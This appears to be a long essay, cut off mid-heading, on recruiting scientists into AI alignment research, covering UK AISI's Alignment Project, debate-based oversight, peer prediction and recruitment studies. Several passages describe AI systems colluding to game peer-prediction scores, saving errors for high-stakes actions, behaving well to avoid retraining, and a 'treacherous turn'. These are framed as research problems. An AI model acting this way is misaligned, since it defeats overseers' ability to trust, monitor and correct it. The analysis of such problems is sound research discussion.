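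Hendrycks says that people who knew the field well often gave him opposite advice on drafts, with some dismissing problems in the alignment section that others considered the most critical. He and his coauthors included most directions, so a problem's presence on the list is only weak evidence of its relevance. Hendrycks also says he took about a year to rethink the list after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. New techniques regularly make older machine learning methods obsolete, but datasets and research communities tend to survive. Recruiting people to work on a problem may therefore have lasting value even if the problem soon goes out of date, provided the people stay.

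### The Alignment Project

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for machine-learning researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to turn the worry into research problems for a much wider group when it opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that joined the scheme, also advertised up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon.

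UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven research areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation (adjusting a model after its main training, and drawing out what it can do)
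- AI control (limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned)

UK AISI chose research areas that it believed the AI safety community underrated, wrote separate questions for each discipline, and advised readers to go straight to their own. In its *Learning Theory*, for instance, the danger is that a model does well on its training objective and then acts unsafely in a different setting, which is close to what learning theorists already study. Some areas, such as debate, get far more detail than others, mainly because the institute's staff had worked on them.

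Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, its importance to the institute's priorities and their proposed solution. The form had no questions about their views on the risks of AI, and the guidance invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI then judged the entries on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to write a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an adviser from the programme, before a separate panel assessed it. The sponsor could be very useful to an outsider, such as an economist who had the right theorem but didn't know which feature of an AI system it described.

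UK AISI announced the results in February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 applications, and funded 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total.

The first round of grants went to recipients including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. Part of their project concerns "memory design". Developers can build an AI system to forget, which an employer can't do with an employee, and this may offer new ways to shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are applying ideas from physics to optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but developers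 struggle to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The behaviour of the Stanford optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. The team will also test whether a related change makes training faster and models better, so the project could add to capabilities. A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, so the round funded committed people as well as outsiders.

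The institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated without explanation that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute was also losing some of the people behind its alignment work. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit. Researchers from its alignment team also helped found Resolution, a large non-profit that plans to combine theory, experiments and heavy use of automation.

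Unlike the Alignment Project, Resolution invites applications from theorists who agree "with the need to move quickly on alignment", according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A theorist who doubted the urgency could apply to the Alignment Project but would fit badly at Resolution. The grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's fund.

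The Alignment Project's call for proposals rarely mentions catastrophe, and its guidance refers instead to risks to "our collective security". The word "catastrophic" does not appear in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* or *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, so a theorist who followed the advice to skip ahead would not see it. Psychologists would, because UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* warns that future systems may be able to cause "catastrophic harm". Readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about advanced AI, would too, because the version UK AISI posted there describes AI control as a way to prevent catastrophic outcomes. The programme's advisers gave different reasons for supporting it. According to UK AISI, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, hopes that research will clarify how severe the risks are, while the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser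 points out that AI is an attractive target for attackers.

The history of machine learning gives some reason to doubt that theorists from other fields can help much. For years many capable people treated computer vision as a branch of applied mathematics, but the methods that eventually worked came mostly from trial and error with large networks. Many leading experts in older, more mathematical kinds of machine learning then failed to stand out in the newer kind. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, gives the best reply. She argues that proofs are appropriate when a safeguard has to withstand optimisation pressure, that is, when a system is in effect searching for ways around it. Testing covers only the cases someone thought to try, and such a system may find others. This is a good reason to want proofs, though it doesn't show that useful ones exist for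 real neural networks.

### The weak judge as a complexity problem

Scalable oversight, the problem of how a weak judge can check a stronger system, appears in several of the institute's research areas. Each discipline can study it with its own tools, but must first decide what to leave out.

Complexity theorists study how much time or memory a problem requires as it gets bigger. In their version, the judge is a procedure that can take only a limited number of steps, and the systems it judges can take many more. They have studied similar situations, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Debate adds a second powerful party, which tries to expose the first one's false claims.

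Suppose a ledger contains 1,048,576 payments, and an AI system called Alice says they add up to £50 million. The judge has time to look at only one payment. Alice must therefore state a total for each half of the ledger, say £30 million and £20 million, and the judge checks that these add up to £50 million. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too. Bob, a second system that has added up the ledger, points to a half whose total is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single payment is left, and the judge looks it up. If Alice's original total was wrong and Bob chose correctly every time, her figure for that payment is wrong. If she was honest, all her subtotals are right and Bob can't win. The judge has done 20 small additions and looked up one payment, instead of adding up more than a million.

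In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei showed that this idea extends well beyond ledgers. With perfect debaters, a judge whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an extremely long time.

The result depends on Bob being able to find the false half. He can do this with a ledger, but in human experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument whose flaw was too hard to locate. Both debaters may know that a long argument contains an error without knowing where it is. The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob finds nothing, because Bob would also find nothing in a correct argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

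Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If she has hidden an error that neither of them can locate, she has no good way to tell which of his estimates are wrong, so hiding it gains her little.

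The remedy requires that the conclusion not change much when Bob's probabilities change slightly, which excludes some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion is true only if ten independent steps are all true. If Bob gives each step 99%, the conclusion comes out at about 90%, but if he gives each step 95%, it falls to about 60%. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is less fragile. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies this stability requirement, which is equivalent to a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, a description of how easily a function's output changes when parts of its input do. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites 1988 work on interactive proofs alongside the recent papers on debate. The worry has become a fairly normal topic in complexity theory. One of the institute's open questions is whether a particular factor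 in the amount of computation Bob needs can be removed, and a theorist could publish the answer without having any opinion about AI.

This version keeps the gap in ability between judge and system, and an opponent who may lie in any way, but it replaces the human judge with a procedure that the theorist has defined. The theorems describe what happens once both debaters are playing well. They don't show whether training would get them there. Even a very low error rate may be misleading. Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced system could choose where they fall. A system that errs once in a thousand actions will err about 1,000 times in a million. If those errors are random, most may be harmless, but a hostile system could save them for the actions that matter most.

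### The weak judge as an economic problem

An economist would see a principal, such as an employer, who depends on an agent that knows more and may have different goals. The problem is to find a reward that makes honesty the agent's best choice.

For some questions the answer is well known. Suppose an AI system privately believes that a program has a probability p of being free of serious bugs. It reports a probability q, and later somebody finds out the truth. The system gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if the program is sound and 1 − q² if it is not. Its expected reward is

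p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²)

The derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when q = p. For a system that is 70% confident, the expected reward is 0.79 if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%.

But a weak judge may never find out the truth. Peer prediction, a method for getting honest answers from online workers, works without it by scoring each report on how much it helps predict someone else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the method to language models. Suppose half of all programs have a bug, and two models each reach the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent errors. A blind guess at the second model's verdict has a 50% chance of being right. An honest report from the first model raises that chance to 82%, because both models are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. A random report would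 leave the chance at 50% and score zero.

The simplest version of this method fails if the models coordinate. If both answered "bug" whenever a program's name began with a vowel, they would predict each other perfectly and score better than honest models. Two copies of the same model might settle on such a pattern without communicating. The institute lists collusion between AI systems among its questions for economists.

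The economic version keeps the conflict of interest and hidden knowledge that the optimistic picture of AI as a tool leaves out, but its standard assumptions fit AI less well. In one well-known result, the best contract for an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do pays the worker a fixed share of the output. According to UK AISI, this result assumes that none of the worker's possible actions, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. Someone who fears catastrophe can't assume that. Economists also usually treat an agent's preferences as fixed, but training changes an AI system's preferences in response to what it does, so a system that understood this might behave well to avoid being changed. The institute asks economists to work on both problems, which would require new economic theory to solve.

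### The weak judge as a psychological problem

Cognitive scientists can directly study the people who judge a model's work. In the institute's version of the problem, developers train a model on ratings from people who have less knowledge than the model, limited attention, and shared biases. The main question is how to combine their judgements, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems, so that the model learns to produce good work and not just work that looks good.

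Adding raters reduces random errors but strengthens any bias the raters share. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and more raters would improve on that. But suppose a confident tone sways all of them, so that each is right only 40% of the time on confidently worded answers. A majority of three is then right only 35.2% of the time on those answers, and adding raters makes it worse. Training would teach the model to exploit this bias.

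Researchers can test possible remedies with ordinary experiments. They might give more weight to confident raters, let raters discuss an answer before rating it, or let them question the model. They could also measure how often people ignore a helpful AI assistant or follow a mistaken one. Other experiments could study auditors who look for sabotage in a long stream of almost entirely harmless work, where it is hard to stay alert. Airport security screeners have the same difficulty, so these experiments would be useful to people with no interest in AI.

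This version includes the human errors that the theorems leave out. But experimenters can only score the raters on questions whose answers somebody can eventually establish, and the cases that people fear most may not have such answers. The models in the experiments are also less capable than the ones people fear. A bias that does little harm today might become serious if a much stronger system searched for it systematically.

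Work on one version can correct work on another. Barnes's experiments with people exposed a weakness in debate that theorists then tried to fix, and the institute wants psychologists to test the revised method on people. Irving has also examined how to strengthen debate against systematic human error. A theorem may hold only if the judge makes few mistakes of a certain kind, and an experiment can estimate how many such mistakes people make.

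Someone still has to combine the recruits' results, and the recruits have little reason to do it themselves. The theorist can publish the theorem and the psychologist the experiment, even if neither result is useful to the other. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's alignment team handled this. The team started from a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, and broke it into smaller problems that different people could solve in parallel. Each recruit could then work on one problem without accepting the reasons behind the whole argument. The people who wrote the argument had to understand those reasons and check that the solutions fitted together. Some of them have since left for Resolution.

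## Does it bring in more researchers?

A funder could answer this question with an experiment. It would write two versions of a call for proposals, with the same problems, grants and deadline. One version would require applicants to explain how their project lowers catastrophic risk, and the other would present the problems as worth solving regardless of that risk. The funder would send each version to a random half of a long list of scientists, count the applicants from each half, and check a few years later how many were still working on alignment.

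The number of scientists who apply and the number who stay in the field both matter. Suppose 3,800 scientists receive each version of a call for applications, and 2% answer the one about catastrophe while 3% answer the other. That makes 76 applicants for the first and 114 for the second. With much shorter mailing lists, a difference of this size could easily go undetected. If the funder supported everyone, and half of the first group but only a quarter of the second stayed in the field, the call about catastrophe would produce 38 researchers and the other 28 or 29. These figures are invented, but the pattern is possible because someone who fears a catastrophe has a reason to stay after the grant runs out.

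The studies closest to such a trial, by Vael Gates and by Field, measured what machine-learning researchers thought of texts and arguments, but did not count applications. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, but it didn't randomly assign different wordings, so nobody can say how many a call requiring belief in catastrophic risk would have drawn. Single cases, such as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's move into alignment research, can't show how common such moves are.

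### What machine-learning researchers liked reading

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), a pilot study by Gates and Collin Burns, came closest to comparing wordings. Gates and Burns chose authors at random from three large machine-learning conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety in a set order. These participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

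The opening posts of Jacob Steinhardt's series "More is Different for AI" came first on all three ratings. Joe Carlsmith's recorded talk "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" came last overall. The talk was based on a much longer report, and Gates and Burns assigned only its first 37 minutes. In their comments, researchers said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people who worked on AI.

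The eight pieces differed in too many other ways to show that talk of catastrophe puts researchers off. Steinhardt's was a few short posts by a machine-learning researcher who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, while Carlsmith's was a talk by a philosopher. Length alone probably doesn't explain the result, since 48 minutes of another talk came second. Its speaker, Gates, was running the study and was not an AI researcher. Technical standing doesn't explain everything either. Paul Christiano, who also helped write that paper, came only sixth with a talk on current alignment work, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, finished in the middle with an essay warning about the dangers.

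The agreement scores are even harder to interpret. Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment, so sceptics had less to disagree with, which may have raised the posts' scores. Because everyone went through the material in the same order, tiredness or contrast with an earlier piece could also have affected the later ratings.

Liking an essay about alignment also doesn't mean a researcher will change what they work on, and none of the eight pieces came with a grant or a deadline.

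### What 97 conversations changed

Gates had already interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another of the field's main conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. Participants were fairly evenly split on both. Some expected testing to catch any problem before release, and others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too.

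Five to six months later, 51% of those Gates contacted again reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. Almost everyone (95%) responded to the follow-up, but the original participants had all agreed to a long conversation about the future of AI, which uninterested researchers would be more likely to refuse. There was also no comparison group, and some participants might have changed their minds anyway during a year of rapid progress in AI.

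Gates has answers from 55 participants on whether they wanted to work on alignment, and 13 of them (24%) were potentially interested. That share may be too high, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments or who thought human-level AI would never arrive. If none of the 42 participants without answers were interested, the share would fall to 13%. Neither figure measures how many people went on to work on alignment.

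Their reasons are more useful to a recruiter than the percentages. Almost all of the 13 said they would need more knowledge of the subject, a more specific research question, or some incentive to take it up. Some of the uninterested said alignment was not their problem to solve, because their priorities and skills were in other areas. Some wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems first, and others felt too far from the forefront of AI to contribute.

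This is fairly good evidence that a concrete problem helps. It is much weaker evidence for dropping the requirement to believe, because many of the people asking for a research question had just spent about an hour discussing the danger and found it at least worth considering. They might have responded just as well to a concrete problem in a call that was about catastrophe throughout.

### Terms that experts don't know

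Some researchers may ignore an invitation because they don't recognise the subject. Field asked AI experts how well they knew several terms from alignment research. Among the academics, 30% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 63% for scalable oversight and 70% for instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals. Specialists don't know every term in their own field, though, and 44% of the same group said they knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard tool for modelling how variables depend on each other.

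The figure for scalable oversight raises doubts about the approach, because scalable oversight is one of the concrete problems that recruiters have offered since 2016. Leaving catastrophe out of an invitation doesn't help people understand it if they have never heard the technical term.

Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but it could equally be that worried people are more likely to read it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also attended, who knew the terms and feared the risk. Even a group that small could produce much of the pattern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting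 the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

Unlike Gates and Burns, Field randomly assigned participants to one of four texts, and the baseline news article never mentioned existential risk. Readers found Russell's warning the most convincing, but differences in how much the texts changed opinions were not statistically significant. Only 87 participants got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. One respondent complained of a text that "there is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field asked about beliefs, though, and a text could make someone more or less willing to apply for a grant without changing their beliefs.

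Neither Field nor Gates studied scientists outside AI, who may react differently. A cryptographer or psychologist has less reason to feel accused by a warning about AI, but may find it harder to judge whether a proposed research problem is a good one, and may rely more on the reputation of whoever proposes it.

### A test on the public

Much larger samples exist for the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The purpose was to find out what would make people take actions such as signing a petition or contacting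 their local representative.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last across all demographics, but the detailed results show it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, the age of many students a research programme might want to attract.

The method produces a ranking, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. And people often say they would sign a petition without signing one.

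For recruiting scientists, the bigger problem is that the test didn't offer participants any research to do. A worried citizen can act on a message about children in a few minutes, whereas a physicist who takes up alignment may give up years of other work. The physicist also wants to know whether the problem is solvable and whether a journal would publish the answer, and neither question arises with a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly partly because people avoid thinking about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Their employers include a communications agency and organisations that want stronger AI policy. They had a practical interest in messages that mobilise voters, and the study is better suited to finding those than to showing how to recruit scientists.

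### What it costs to change subject

The most relevant evidence about scientists outside AI comes from medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites applications on a particular topic instead of letting scientists propose their own. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. An economist can compare each invitation's topic with a scientist's earlier work and see who applies as the two get further apart or the budget rises.

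Myers found that getting scientists to change research direction is expensive. In an earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that a qualitatively small change would take four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting budget of about $330,000. The published abstract gives no figure but still reports that even a move to marginally different topics takes a substantial amount of money.

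Similarity mattered far more than the budget. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), from the American Economic Association, the journal's publisher, illustrates this. Among scientists ranked by how close their earlier work was to the topic, the effect of similarity on the chance of applying was roughly 100 times larger for those in the top 1% than for those at the 80th percentile.

The sums on offer in alignment look small by this standard. The Alignment Project's grants averaged about £450,000 for a whole project. But the comparison is rough, since a biologist may need a laboratory and staff, while a theorist who changes subject mainly gives up time. Researchers can also take on an alignment side project without abandoning their existing work. Myers studied people responding to official calls within medicine, and a mathematician moving into AI might find the change easier or harder.

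Recruiters who follow this approach drop the demand for belief and also restate the problem in terms the scientist already uses. The study suggests that the restatement matters more. NIH scientists didn't have to accept anything as contentious as AI catastrophe, and they were still very reluctant to change topics. If the same is true elsewhere, dropping the demand for belief removes one obstacle but leaves a larger one. A question about contracts is much closer to an economist's existing work than a general appeal to make AI safe, and a recruiter could send that question along with a frank warning about catastrophe.

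Scientists who think that millions of lives are at stake may accept a lower salary or a few unproductive years to move into alignment research, and sceptics lack that reason to do so. Fear of catastrophe was among the motives described in recent interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, mostly from fields such as policy, law and technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. All 18 had already decided to make the attempt, so the interviews can't show how many other people would have responded to an invitation that didn't appeal to catastrophic risk.

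Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the extra cost. If that carried over to alignment, paying a few strong outsiders to move might be better value than attracting many new applicants.

### Growth and its other causes

The field has grown. One count of staff at safety organisations found about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Staff working on policy and other non-technical questions rose from about 100 to 500. The count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many academics who study the same problems under another name. Even at one Berkeley centre it did include, a member thought there were about 18 technical staff, while the count lists 10. It would probably also miss a sceptical theorist with a grant from the Alignment Project, who is the sort of person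 this approach is meant to recruit.

More of these people appear in conference papers. A language model sorted the 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2019 to 2026 based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
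| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Most of the recent papers came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth, but including them wouldn't change these proportions much.

A supporter of the approach could reasonably see these outsiders as people who took up the problems without joining the movement, but the figures don't record the authors' beliefs or motives. Some may have been doing similar work already and started calling it safety when the label became popular. The boundary of safety research is also uncertain, because the largest category is interpretability, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and people study the insides of models for many reasons.

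The timing fits other explanations better. Amodei and colleagues published their list in 2016 and Hendrycks and colleagues theirs in 2021, yet safety papers were still only 1% of the total in 2022. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed a very large audience what language models could do. Researchers could now observe failures that earlier papers had illustrated with imaginary robots. The lists may have prepared people to study these failures, but they didn't produce rapid growth before ChatGPT was released.

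Belief in the risk became more respectable at about the same time. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If this drew researchers in, the field grew partly because more people believed in the risk, whereas this approach tries to recruit people without requiring that belief.

Funding and jobs also increased. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. A doctoral student in computer science typically earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so a route into an AI company is attractive whatever the student thinks about catastrophic risk.

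The best-known route is MATS, a fellowship that pairs mostly early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety. MATS said its autumn 2026 fellows would receive $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing and meals. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

That growth may have slowed since. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 applications for summer 2026, the most of any cohort, and 1,296 for the cohort before. But the 2026 figure seems to include everyone who entered the first stage, while the earlier figures include only people who finished the whole application. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows for that cohort, and the programme accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants that summer, so about 2,300 people must have entered the first stage. By the same measure, applications were roughly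 flat between summer 2025 and summer 2026.

MATS is also a poor example of recruitment without belief. In its summer 2026 call, MATS described its subject as "reducing risks from unaligned AI" and called this one of the world's most urgent problems. The application form asked people to rank the risks from AI, and the programme scored their rankings against a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors put 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth on their lists of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth. High scorers may also have been stronger in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a programme can evidently name the danger, favour applicants who share its view of it, and attract thousands of people. We don't know whether a more neutral call would have attracted more.

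Some of the only figures on who stays come from MATS, which says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. These people had chosen a programme about AI risk, so the figure doesn't show how many sceptics would stay. In a later survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were better research skills, named by 32 people, and a stronger CV, named by 30. The 123 respondents were volunteers, and satisfied alumni are more likely to volunteer, but the answers suggest that ordinary career benefits matter even to people who enter through a programme about risk.

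Demand for posts has grown much faster than supply. Technical staff roughly doubled in the three years to 2025, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Many safety organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors who want to join. An established economist or complexity theorist might do more to relieve that shortage than another thousand students would. Recruiting without requiring belief in catastrophic risk would help most in attracting such established researchers. In the 2025 staff count, the organisations classed as interdisciplinary employed ten of the roughly 620 technical researchers.

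## Should the invitation mention catastrophe?

An economist or complexity theorist with an established career will want to know what an invitation is for, and the recruiter has to decide how much to say about catastrophe. Some people think catastrophe should not define the field. Others would leave it in the background, others would open with it, and still others would state it without asking anyone to agree.

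### Taking catastrophe out of the definition

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) objects to presenting AI safety, the field that includes alignment, as an effort to prevent existential catastrophe. It argues that this may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, give the public the impression that safety is only about extreme scenarios, and lead people who doubt those scenarios to resist safety measures in general.

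To find out what safety researchers work on, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning" with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the citations. They kept 383 of these, about one in seven, after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

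The review sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training images. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", such as agents tampering with their own reward or resisting correction. A few papers in that group discuss existential risk directly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always advanced in steps. Early aircraft inspections, for instance, developed into strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures.

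The review shows that much safety research doesn't mention extinction, which is encouraging for anyone recruiting sceptics. But the search terms partly determined this result, since a search for "robust" will find papers about coping with noisy data. The review also leaves out online forums such as LessWrong and most unpublished or company research, where people who fear catastrophe often present their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits and say they don't want to diminish work on existential risk. They did not ask researchers whether the existential framing had put them off, so the three drawbacks remain conjectures. The number of safety papers of this kind has grown since 2016, so the framing evidently didn't stop engineers from doing the work, though it may have kept some of them away from the field's meetings and funders.

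A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms throughout. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also found the complaint largely unsupported. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how such talk affects funding, expertise and institutional agendas. Those effects matter more than public concern to a scientist choosing a research subject.

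Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a more philosophical case for their broad definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They ask which concept of the field would best explain what its research has in common and best help to reduce harm. To answer the second part, they imagine three research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they would prevent, another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They argue that the first would prevent the most harm, because the other two reject useful projects before considering their merits.

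Another objection to the catastrophe-only definition is that it shuts out researchers who don't already worry about catastrophe, since they are less likely to present experiments on today's models as lessons for future systems.

One objection to a broader definition is that work on catastrophe would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still win funding if it had more merit than other work. But they suspect that it does not. This makes the argument less neutral, because the merit of such work depends on how likely catastrophe is, which is what people disagree about. A committee of sceptics could rank every project in good faith and fund nothing that a recruiter worried about catastrophe cares about. That recruiter could accept the broad definition for choosing whom to invite to a conference, but not for choosing what to fund.

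### Keeping the motive in the background

Dan Hendrycks was worried about catastrophe when he drew up his 2021 list of problems, but he chose to say little about it. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors avoided phrases such as "AGI" because they didn't want to alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", they left existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or wrote "permanent catastrophe". He would have liked to explain at length how spotting anomalies could help against engineered microbes and deceptive AI systems.

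Hendrycks had reasons beyond tact. He thought safe systems would require many small improvements, more than a few "card-carrying x-risk researchers" could produce by themselves. He also expected that researchers who had not learned to deal with existing risks would be even less prepared for unfamiliar ones. And some of the problems are worth solving without any appeal to catastrophe. A security researcher can see why detecting backdoors matters without knowing that Hendrycks also regards it as practice for detecting a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

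This was a mild form of silence. Hendrycks and his co-authors said nothing false and rated each problem's importance for catastrophe in an appendix, and Hendrycks described the omissions in a public newsletter. In a later post, he and a co-author set out the existential-risk motive for each area and explained that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion in the paper. Anyone curious about the motive could find it, but a reader who saw only the main text could miss how much it mattered to Hendrycks.

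### What a recruit would want to know

A recruiter owes more information to someone considering a grant or a job than to someone reading a list of problems. The reader can try a problem for a week and give up, but a grant or a job may take several years.

Suppose a statistician is considering spending five years on methods for spotting anomalies. She may have no interest in catastrophe, but she has good reasons to care that her funder does, which she wouldn't learn from a technical description of the problem. The funder may stop paying for a method that works well in factories if it seems unlikely to catch a system that hides its aims. Colleagues may assume that she shares the funder's beliefs. She might also refuse money from some sources, or want to know who else will use her results.

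Leaving out the motive can also affect which problem a recruit chooses. In the invented example from the first section, the worried reader would leave present work for the shutdown mechanism only because it would be valuable if the danger is real. A recruiter who described only the ordinary benefits would lose that reader. The omission makes no difference to a complete sceptic, but it deprives an undecided reader of useful information.

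Hendrycks's two lists suggest how this might happen in practice. The later one includes "power-averseness", which means getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need. He and his co-author give it the highest rating for importance and neglectedness, but they expect it to make models less capable by default and perhaps less valuable to buyers. The 2021 list of twelve problems has no separate entry for it. Hendrycks may have thought of it later, but it would be hard to interest anyone in this problem without mentioning loss of control.

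Researchers with different motives may approach the same problem differently. Hendrycks and his co-author distinguish honesty, where a model's statements match what it represents internally, from truthfulness, where the statements must also be correct. Suppose a medical model gives wrong advice about a drug. A researcher who only wants better advice would naturally teach the model more pharmacology, which adds to its capabilities. Hendrycks and his co-author want methods that detect when a model's answer contradicts its internal representations. They chose this narrower goal so that the research would not make models more capable. A recruit who hears only that the project is about trustworthy answers could do excellent work that the funder didn't want.

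### What discovery does to trust

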